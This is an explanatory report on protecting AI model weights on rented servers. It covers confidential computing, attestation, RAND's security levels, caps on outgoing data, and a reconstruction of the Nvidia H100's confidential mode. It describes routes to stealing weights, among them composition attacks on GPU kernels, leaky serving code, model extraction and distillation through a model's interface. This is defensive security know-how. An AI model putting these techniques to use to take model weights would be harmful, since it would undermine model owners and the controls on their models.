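# Hardware protection of AI model weights, and why cloud providers build it

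## What model weights are and how hardware can protect them

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, so the organisation that trained it, the model owner, usually wants to keep them secret. This is difficult on rented computers, because the people who administer a computer can ordinarily read everything in its memory. Hardware protection aims to prevent this. Chip makers build circuits that block access to a region of memory, even by the machine's own operating system, and that produce signed evidence of which program is running inside it.

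### Why a copy is as good as the original

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in each layer is multiplication of the form y = Wx, where x is the input list, W is a large grid of weights and y is the output list. The order and layout of the operations is the model's architecture. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well, and afterwards they stay fixed. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

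A copy of a model's weights works exactly like the original, so a thief avoids nearly all the expense of developing the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to rebuild such a model would also need the training data and the developer's unpublished methods. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The architecture is hard to protect, since many employees know it, an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

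The thief can then use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot get the copy back. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. The paper explains that weights are still easier to guard than know-how, because know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas weights are a single digital object that an owner can keep in a few places. Weights are also large, and terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a page of notes.

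### Where ordinary encryption stops

A company that has trained a language model and wants to sell access to it might rent a server from a cloud provider. The server contains several GPUs, chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel and are the most common kind of AI accelerator. The model's weights are *at rest* on the provider's disks, *in transit* on the network between disk and server, and *in use* while the GPUs are multiplying with them. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) distinguishes these three states for all data. It was published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers.

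Encryption at rest and in transit is routine, and Microsoft says its Azure cloud already does both. Protecting weights in use is harder, because arithmetic on numbers encrypted with ordinary methods gives meaningless results. The server therefore has to decrypt the weights before the GPU can compute y = Wx, and a service that answers questions around the clock keeps them decrypted in memory the whole time. Customers' prompts have the same problem. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, notes that a prompt loses its protection when a model processes it.

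Homomorphic encryption does permit arithmetic on encrypted data. As *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) explains, a client encrypts an input, the server computes directly on the encrypted values, and only the client can read the encrypted result. This takes so much computation that special hardware is still needed to hide prompts from a server. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model of eight billion weights, small by current standards, on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, about a hundred words, took 366 seconds, down from 1,652 seconds with an earlier method on the same hardware. Writing the answer takes longer. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) got the same model down to just under 100 seconds per token, so an answer of 300 words would take about eleven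 hours.

Both of these systems encrypt only the user's text. The server holds the weights unencrypted, so a company that distrusts the server's operator gets no protection for them. Encrypting the weights as well would turn every multiplication by a weight into a multiplication of two encrypted numbers, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies as substantially more computationally demanding than the other operations. *FAME* (2025) describes an accelerator for this case and observes that most work on speeding up homomorphic encryption has assumed an unencrypted model. The Confidential Computing Consortium also notes that a typical homomorphic scheme doesn't provide assurance that the server ran the right program.

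Another cryptographic method, multi-party computation, splits the secret among several computers so that none of them holds all of it. According to Fan and colleagues, its drawbacks are that the computers must exchange large volumes of data throughout the calculation and that the protocols often depend on assumptions, for example that the participants do not collude. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that homomorphic methods are not yet mature enough for AI at commercial scale, and the 2026 measurements are consistent with that. The weights of large models therefore have to be decrypted somewhere, and their security depends on who can read them there.

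### Three parties who do not trust one another

Running a model on a rented server involves three parties. The company that owns the model wants to hide the weights and architecture from the cloud provider and from its own customers. The user wants to hide prompts and answers, which may contain medical records or trade secrets, from the provider and perhaps from the model owner too. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the cloud provider, which operates the machine, wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that the provider has its own concern, which is that a tenant's software may be malicious and may try to break out into the rest of the data centre. The provider therefore also needs to isolate the tenant's software from the rest of the data centre.

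A system can protect prompts without protecting weights, and vice versa. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells a service that hides customers' data from both the cloud provider and Cohere itself. Kerner presents it as an answer to businesses' worries about what AI developers see and retain. For model owners, Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, has published a standard that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine meets conditions the model's builder has set. A provider's brochure may use "confidential" for either kind of protection, so readers should check which one it means.

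The user and the machine's operator can also be the same organisation, as when a bank or government ministry insists on running a model in its own data centre. The model owner then has to hide the weights from a customer that has physical possession of the machine.

### How the hardware approach works

*Confidential computing* protects data while a machine is processing it. The computation runs inside a hardware-isolated environment, called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE) or enclave, that can supply evidence of what it is running. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing the data inside, altering the data, or altering the code. On the rented server, the company's decrypted weights and the program that serves the model sit inside the TEE, and an administrator who tries to read that memory gets ciphertext or an error.

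The isolation has to come from hardware because each layer of a computer can interfere with the layers above it. If an operating-system module provided the isolation, someone who controlled the operating system could load another module to switch it off. When the chip provides it, the company no longer has to trust the operating system, the driver vendors or the provider's staff, but it still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

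Cloud providers commonly use a program called a hypervisor to divide a physical machine into several virtual ones. The hypervisor can normally read the memory of them all. A *confidential virtual machine* is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE, with its memory encrypted so that the host, meaning the hypervisor and everything else outside the virtual machine, can't read it. The company can conveniently install its usual operating system and serving software in it, but all this software is then inside the protected boundary, where a bug in any of it could expose the weights. The boundary also has to include the GPU, which does the multiplication. Nvidia's H100 has confidential computing features for this purpose.

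All the checks that follow depend on a *root of trust*, usually a secret key that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. The company has never seen the server it rents and may not know where it is, so it relies on the chip maker having put a unique key in the processor and on nobody having extracted that key since. If someone has extracted it, the scheme fails without warning, because an attacker with the key can produce signatures that look the same as the real chip's, as Help Net Security points out.

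A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the firmware or software that the machine has loaded. Changing a single character of the program changes the hash. The company computes the expected hash of its serving program in advance, so if an administrator has substituted a version that writes the weights to a disk, the hashes will not match. A match shows only that the machine loaded this exact program. Someone has to read the code to establish whether the program itself leaks the weights.

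*Attestation* is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the chip and what it has loaded. In the consortium's outline, the company sends the server a fresh challenge, such as a random number. The trusted hardware gathers its measurements and signs them together with the challenge, using a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The company then checks the signature, compares the measurements with the values it expected, and confirms that the reply contains its challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

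*Key release* happens only after this check. The company's key service sends the weights' decryption key to the TEE and nowhere else. Until then, the provider stores the weights as an encrypted file that it cannot read.

### Who makes the protection and who switches it on

Chipmakers build most of these features, and cloud providers rent them out. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, lists the processor technologies of AMD, Intel and Arm alongside the cloud offerings of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* describes one machine type that pairs Nvidia H100 GPUs with Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential virtual machines. Nvidia and Intel designed the protection, Google offers it in a particular configuration, and the customer has to create the right kind of virtual machine and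 then enable confidential mode on the GPU. If a company rents an H100 and skips those steps, its weights don't get this protection, even though the chip supports it.

Amazon is the main exception. Its cloud division, AWS, isolates workloads with its own Nitro System, so AWS supplies the root of trust and is also the party the model owner wants to shut out. The customer therefore relies on AWS to restrict its own access, though this does not make the design weak. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders have difficulty verifying such a provider's internal restrictions, and they point to a review of the Nitro System by the security firm NCC Group as a partial remedy.

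Smaller cloud providers depend on their suppliers' timetables. CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a cloud provider that specialises in AI computing), said in an October 2026 press release that it "intends to extend" Nvidia's third-generation confidential computing to its customers, starting with selected bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines rented to one tenant. Nvidia launched its own bare-metal option on 21 October, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Nvidia intends it for developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, who want to run them on other companies' dedicated servers without exposing the weights.

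The company in the example must still decide which thefts it wants to stop, because a curious technician and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences. RAND grades these defences on a scale of five security levels. The company must also set up the server so that the key reaches only the right program, find out how much this slows the server and what it costs, and judge whether the chip maker's promises hold against the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. The cloud provider must decide whether offering the protection would earn enough to pay for it. Governments also have an interest, since a chip that can give a model owner signed evidence of what it is running could, in principle, give similar evidence to a regulator or a treaty partner.

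## Deciding which thefts the hardware has to stop

A *threat model* is a written statement of what an organisation wants to protect, which attackers it expects, and which attacks it leaves to other defences. A company that plans to run its model on a rented server needs to protect every usable copy of the weights, including those on its own machines. It lists the ways each attacker could reach a copy and matches each one to a defence. Confidential computing works well against some of these thefts but has no effect on others, so a company that skips this step may pay for the feature and still have its weights stolen.

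### RAND's attackers and security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as exploiting software bugs, stealing passwords and getting around access controls. Others involve eavesdropping, breaking into buildings, tampering with suppliers' products, bribing or blackmailing staff, or attacking the AI model itself. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real targets. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

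RAND also divided attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level for each class. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals, capable groups with little interest in this target |
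| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

The experts estimated the chance that a single operation using each method would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security. For bribing an employee, they put the chance at no more than 20 percent for the two weakest classes, 60 to 80 percent for the SL3 and SL4 classes, and over 80 percent for the strongest. Getting a spy hired is harder: the chance stays at 20 percent or less for crime syndicates, then rises to 40 to 60 percent for intelligence agencies and over 80 percent for a top-priority state operation. RAND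 also identified eight methods that only the two strongest classes are likely to manage, and a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them.

These figures are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about strong ones, and RAND warns that the scores may understate the threat because most of the advanced operations that states carry out never become public. RAND's point that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another is more useful than the scores. For example, encrypted memory doesn't stop a bribed employee from handing over his own copy of the file.

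### What the higher levels ask of confidential computing

RAND first calls for confidential computing at SL4, but SL3 already limits how a company can rent machines. It asks that devices holding the weights not run other organisations' work, which cloud servers commonly do. A confidential virtual machine on a shared server therefore does not meet SL3 as RAND wrote it, however good its encryption. SL4 calls for at least a separate room for the owner's hardware, and RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet its requirements for storing weights.

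At SL4 RAND sets three conditions on the TEE:

- It must include protection against physical attack. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not have this.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never exist anywhere else.
- The TEE must run only signed code that the owner has specified in advance and that someone has audited. This code may decrypt the weights, run the model and return its answer, and it must be unable to output anything else.

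Ordinary key release doesn't meet the condition on keys, because the owner's key service also holds the key, and someone who breaks into that service can get the key without attacking the chip. An owner can reduce this risk by guarding the service, but the service still belongs in the threat model alongside the rented server.

For SL5, RAND proposes a device modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed unit that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request but never reveals them. The new device would hold the weights in a tamperproof enclosure and perform inference (answering queries) and limited fine-tuning (further training). Its circuits would make it unable to output the weights, even if an attacker got malicious code signed. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and left several design questions open, such as how many units could work together on one large model. The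 alternative is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, which suits training and research better than serving customers.

The experts disagreed about whether these upper levels make sense. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights.

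### Where current chips fall short of SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the top level. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI developers and data-centre companies, and published version 0.1 in March 2026. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

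They assume this attacker may control the server around the accelerator, listen to the cables between accelerators, or attack the chip physically. Each accelerator therefore needs its own root of trust, with an identity fixed at manufacture and keys that the server cannot read. The accelerator itself must decide which parts of its memory the server may access, encrypt its traffic to other accelerators, and refuse to run code without a valid signature. It also needs tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, which includes the computing cores and memory as well as the small component that stores the keys.

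Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, rely on a TEE in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, so an attacker who defeats that processor also undermines the GPU's protection. Like other commercial makers, Nvidia also excludes physical attacks from the threats it promises to resist. A buyer can check for such exclusions before any testing by reading the manufacturer's threat model, which lists the attacks for which the company accepts no responsibility.

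Thiergart and colleagues identify another gap, which they call composition attacks. A GPU runs a long sequence of small programs called kernels, each of which might be harmless alone. For example, one kernel might copy a block of memory, and another might return a block to the server as output. If a hostile server can choose the order, it could use the first kernel to copy the weights to where the second will output them. Signing each kernel doesn't prevent this. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC has the accelerator's firmware check that kernels run in an approved order. Another option is to merge many kernels into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak the weights. Merging doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it may be harder for the model owner to implement.

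The task force wants AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. New chip features take years to develop, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. The protected network in the draft has no public connections, so it covers training and internal use but offers little to a company that wants to sell access to its model from a rented server.

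### What level AI developers have reached

AI developers' safety policies often tie security to the attackers a model should withstand, but outsiders can learn little from them about the security a developer has achieved. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that developers' levels were not public. Her own estimate was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few might have had some SL4 measures, and some were much lower. The estimate is well over a year old and comes from someone who campaigns for higher security, but it is still useful because she has contact with the companies' security teams.

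The SL5 draft lists senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors. This suggests interest in SL5 but doesn't commit either company to reaching it, since the draft states that a contributor's name doesn't imply endorsement.

A claim to have reached a level is also hard to check. RAND presented its levels as a guide, not a standard or a compliance scheme, so two companies could both claim SL3 and mean different things. Formal standards are being developed. For a July workshop, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework for data-centre security. NIST has also drafted its own guidance, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* suggests that the agency's expectations may become part of federal purchasing rules. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the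 top level. Until a standard is settled, a customer or investor should ask a developer which attackers it has planned for and who has tested the defences.

### Which routes a TEE closes

The table below applies this to the company with the rented server, assuming the TEE covers both the main processor and the GPU and works as its maker intends.

| Route to the weights | Effect of a TEE | What the owner still needs |
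|---|---|---|
| A rogue administrator at the cloud provider reads the server's memory | Stops it | A key service that checks the attestation |
| An attacker takes over the host's operating system or hypervisor | Stops direct reading, helps against indirect attacks | Serving code that a hostile host cannot trick into leaking |
| Another tenant breaks out of its own virtual machine | Helps | A machine with no other tenants |
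| Someone opens the server or attaches equipment to it | Helps, to a degree that depends on the chip | Guards, inspections and tamper-resistant hardware |
| An employee of the model owner copies the weights | Helps only if every copy is inside a TEE | Few people with access, and approval by two people |
| An attacker finds an unencrypted copy left from training | Irrelevant | A list of all copies, and deletion of those not in use |
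| The owner approves serving code that contains a hidden leak | Irrelevant | An independent audit and a limit on outgoing data |
| A customer trains an imitation on the model's answers | Irrelevant | Limits on queries and detection of suspicious use |

A TEE protects best against the people who run the machine. It also helps against other tenants, because a tenant who breaks out of its own virtual machine finds only encrypted memory. Tenants who share hardware may still learn something from side channels, such as the timing of operations, but a dedicated machine removes most of that risk. Protection against physical access is the least certain entry in the table, because researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on TEEs and chips differ in how well they resist them.

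The model owner's copies are often easier to steal than the one on the rented server. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their own workstations and laptops. RAND asks owners at SL3 to move all copies to a few controlled servers, and suggests that at most 20 people be able to make new ones. Some of its experts wanted to limit all access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also points out that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give the user full access to the weights, so an owner cannot put everything in a TEE and keep using these tools as before.

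The same model may also run on several kinds of chip. In the blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip they run on. elsiejang1 also reported that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator. An owner should check whether each chip it uses now supports confidential computing, because a thief needs only one unprotected deployment to steal the whole model.

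Approved code needs close reading, because code that leaks weights can look harmless. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight when given its position in the file. Someone who calls it for every position gets all the weights. Another example is a research tool that lets an engineer choose any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors in training) and returns the result. The engineer can pick formulas whose results reveal the weights, and attestation would not detect either leak.

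### Limiting how fast data can leave

The main complement to a TEE is a cap on outgoing data, which works because a model is much larger than its answers. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 TB. Copying them out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, an ordinary speed for an office network. At 1 megabyte per second, it takes about 11.6 days, which gives a security team some time to notice.

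A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND points out that models still perform decently with four bits per weight, which halves the file in this example. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each word, and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises owners to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. The table shows the effect of several caps for the full terabyte and for a tenth of it.

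| Cap on outgoing data | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's limit for an isolated SL5 network) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 percent of the weights' size a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB an hour (RAND's example for a research server at SL3) | 285 years | 29 years |

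The SL5 allowance covers disks and paper as well as network traffic, and several people must approve each transfer, so it is stricter than it looks beside the SL4 example. Caps on individual accounts also need to take into account how much an attacker could take by combining accounts. RAND suggests that perhaps 50 approved researchers might each receive 1 GB of output a month. One dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to take the full terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 100 GB in two months.

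A cap set in hardware, for example with a deliberately slow cable, works even if nobody detects the theft. This matters because monitoring methods that suit ordinary company networks may be infeasible at the data rates of AI work, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Thiergart and colleagues make a physical cap the last line of defence in their SL5 draft, though they haven't settled on how low to set it.

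A cap on outgoing data also limits the answers sent to customers. For a 1 TB model, RAND's SL4 example allows 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, this is 400 tokens per second for the entire installation, enough for perhaps a dozen simultaneous conversations. An owner could split the service into many small installations with a cap on each, but they would all contain the same weights, so an attacker who controlled several could take a different part from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about capping output. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Given these figures, a strict cap seems to suit a research cluster or an internal service much better than a popular public one.

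The SL5 draft proposes ways to save capacity, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area. It also confines each protected area to one building and requires larger transfers between buildings to travel on encrypted disks, which could rule out training a single model across several sites.

The provider of a rented server usually controls the network cables, so it could remove a cap. A cap can therefore protect the company from outside intruders and leaks in its own code, but not from the provider. The TEE protects against the provider, but it doesn't stop leaks in code that the company approved.

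### Copying a model through its interface

Neither a TEE nor a cap prevents imitation by paying customers. In *distillation*, someone collects a model's answers to many questions and trains another model to reproduce them. RAND cites Orca, a 2023 model trained on explanations written by GPT-4. A million answers of 500 tokens each come to about 2 GB of text, well within any cap that a commercial service could tolerate. The imitator doesn't obtain the original weights, and the copy may be worse, but it may be good enough for the imitator's purpose.

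In *model extraction*, an attacker sends a model carefully chosen inputs and calculates some of its weights from the numerical outputs. RAND cites *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, as evidence that this can partly succeed against a commercial system. Owners can make extraction harder by withholding the model's exact probabilities for each possible next token, or by adding a little noise to them.

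Other defences include limiting queries per account, blocking queries that look like distillation, and searching for the same pattern across accounts, since an attacker can open hundreds of them. RAND considers these measures less reliable than most of its other measures because the field is young.

### A threat model for the rented server

The company can now write its threat model. It wants to protect the weights on the rented server, the original file in its own storage, and the decryption key. It relies on the TEE against dishonest staff at the cloud provider and criminals who take over the host, and on access rules, audits and a list of copies against dishonest employees of its own. It accepts that customers may distil the model and will try to slow them down.

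The company should also write down its assumptions. In this case, it assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's root key, that the key service runs somewhere the cloud provider cannot reach, and that guards keep strangers away from the server. If one of these assumptions fails, the company will then know which protections it has lost. It should also decide what would prompt it to revise the document, such as the release of a model that a foreign state would want to steal. A standard rented server would then no longer be adequate by RAND's criteria, and the company would need at least a dedicated room, hardware that resists physical attack, and a strict cap on outgoing data.

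The threat model changes most when the customer owns the machine. A bank that runs the model in its own data centre has unlimited time alone with the server and controls the guards and the network cables. Physical attack then becomes the main threat, and commercial chip makers exclude it from their threat models.

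## How a confidential GPU keeps weights from the machine's operator

Two memories on the rented server will hold the company's weights. The main memory, used by the AMD or Intel processor, consists of modules that plug into the motherboard. The Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the computing cores in the GPU's package. PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the devices in a server, links the main processor to the GPU. On an ordinary server, the operator can read the decrypted weights in the main memory, on the PCIe connection and in the HBM.

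AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two technologies for confidential virtual machines that work with the H100, protect the main memory. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key and encrypts the virtual machine's data on the way to the memory modules. Disks and network cards don't weaken this protection, because they only store or carry data and the virtual machine can encrypt everything it sends them. A GPU, however, needs the plaintext to compute on the data. Nvidia therefore built a second TEE inside the GPU and an encrypted connection between it and the virtual machine.

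Nvidia has published only an outline of this system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver to record its exchanges with an H100, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. Parts of their account are inference because the GPU's own firmware is closed.

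### Starting the GPU with signed firmware

The provider turns on the GPU's confidential mode by changing a setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the change takes effect at the next reset. Because the company doesn't trust the provider, it relies on attestation to check whether the mode is on.

The H100 contains several small processors that run Nvidia's firmware. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU and negotiates keys. The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks commands, wipes memory and, as far as Gu and colleagues could tell, sets up the protected memory and signs attestation reports. Malicious firmware on any of these processors could expose the weights, so each runs only firmware with a valid signature.

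The GSP's firmware passes through memory that the host can read and alter. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, places two firmware images there and sends the FSP the address of the smaller one, along with hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies this image, verifies the signature and runs it. This smaller program then copies the larger image into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts the GSP. If the host has changed either image, the signature check fails.

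A valid signature shows that Nvidia released the firmware, but the firmware may still have bugs. An attacker might try to load an old version that Nvidia signed before anyone found a flaw in it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes such rollback attacks among the threats that the design should stop. According to Nvidia, its Volta chips authenticated their firmware, and the Turing and Ampere generations added a way to revoke it. Hopper, the generation of the H100, added a root of trust on the chip and a record of what the chip loads as it starts.

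### Agreeing on keys over an untrusted connection

The driver and the GSP then open a session using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and setting up secure channels. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the session uses a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets the two sides agree on a secret even though the host can read every message between them. In its textbook form, both sides know two public numbers, a large prime p and another number g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at gᵃᵇ mod p. The host has seen both messages, but working out a or b from them is infeasible if p is large enough.

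The host could still try to pose as the GPU and agree on a secret with the driver. The driver therefore also needs proof that it is talking to a real Nvidia GPU, and this proof depends on the chip's root of trust.

The two sides derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Six protect exchanges with the GSP, and six protect commands and data sent to SEC2. The other 32 belong to the copy engines, which move blocks of memory in and out of the GPU. The H100 has eight of these engines. Gu and colleagues found that each engine has separate keys for each direction of travel and for ordinary programs and the driver, making four keys per engine. Someone who obtained one of these keys could read only the traffic it protects.

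These session keys are separate from the key that decrypts the company's weights file. They protect data moving between one virtual machine and one GPU, and they disappear when the session ends.

### Closing the host's view of the GPU

The administrators of an ordinary server control its GPU through a range of addresses called BAR0. Each address corresponds to one of the GPU's control registers, small storage cells that hold settings and status information. Similar address ranges give access to the GPU's memory. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of the registers and blocks the server from the protected part of the memory.

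Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by acting as a hostile administrator. They read all 16 MB of BAR0 four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with the protection off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that return a value falls from about 333,000 to 1,042. A few registers have to stay visible because the provider needs them to keep the GPU running. But Nvidia doesn't publish what its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether all 1,042 are harmless. Gu and colleagues ask Nvidia to explain them. The scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones a host can still change.

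Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff control the machine remotely even when its operating system is down. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU blocks every route from this controller to customers' data and gives the controller only basic information about the GPU's health. Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a connection engineers use to debug chips. It disables the GPU's performance counters too, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing.

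Developers need the counters to make their programs faster, so Nvidia provides a development mode that keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on. Using this mode for real weights would be a mistake. In fully confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation. The development mode sets this mark automatically, which NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue in its release notes. Attestation reveals the mode, so the company will notice if it runs the check before sending the key to its weights.

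### The protected region of GPU memory

During computation, the weights sit in the Compute Protected Region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. This region resembles the protected memory that Nvidia's GPUs already used to stop viewers from copying decrypted films.

The firewall keeps the host out of this region, and a second rule keeps data from leaking out of it. Once a computing core has accessed the region, the GPU blocks that core from all memory outside it and raises a fault if the core tries to access any. A bug in the serving program therefore cannot write weights into memory that the host can read. Only engines with encryption hardware, mainly the copy engines, can move data out, and they encrypt it first.

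These rules restrict access to the memory but do not encrypt its contents. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a comparison of processor and GPU TEEs, notes that the H100 does not encrypt its HBM. An attacker who could read the signals between the HBM and the computing cores would therefore see the weights. The attacker would first have to open the GPU's package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The main memory is easier to attack because its modules sit in sockets, where someone can insert an interposer, a device that observes or alters the traffic. AMD and Intel therefore encrypt the main memory, while Nvidia relies on the H100's packaging to protect the HBM.

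### Moving the weights through a staging buffer

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the virtual machine cannot write directly into the GPU's protected region. They exchange data through a *staging buffer*, also called a bounce buffer. This is a piece of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all read, so it must only ever hold ciphertext. The weights travel as follows:

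1. The serving program reads the encrypted weights file from the provider's disk into the virtual machine's private memory. After attestation it receives the file's key and decrypts the weights there.
2. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, encrypts a block of weights again with a session key and puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer.
3. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.
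4. The computing cores multiply with the plaintext weights. Results return to the virtual machine by the same route in reverse.

Because CUDA is closed-source, Gu and colleagues could not observe all of this, so they inferred the path of the weights from the keys that CUDA requests. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some direct evidence from a newer chip, the B200. Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, recorded CUDA's calls to an encryption library while it moved 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the virtual machine. They counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each, which matches the size of the buffer. At that size, a terabyte of weights would pass through the buffer in about 1.9 million blocks.

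The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines the session key with a counter that changes for every message, and attaches a short authentication tag. The counter makes identical blocks look different to the host. If the host alters a block, the tag no longer matches. If it resends an old block, decryption fails because the receiver's counter has already advanced. No counter value may be used twice with the same key, so a long-running service eventually needs new keys. According to the August 2025 release notes, the H100's eight-GPU mode cannot replace keys while running, so the company has to shut down the virtual machine and start it again.

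The GPU's commands need protection too, because a host that could change them might change what the GPU does with the weights. For commands that manage memory, SEC2 first checks a set of signed instructions that create 16 command channels inside the protected region. The driver encrypts later commands and sends them through these channels. Gu and colleagues found that some of the accompanying bookkeeping data stays unencrypted, but the secrecy of the weights does not depend on that data.

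### Wiping the GPU before the next customer

When the serving program frees a piece of GPU memory, the driver sends SEC2 a signed command to overwrite it. SEC2 checks the signature and fills the memory with zeros one section at a time, reporting as it finishes each one. The signature stops the host from changing the command, for example to leave part of the memory intact.

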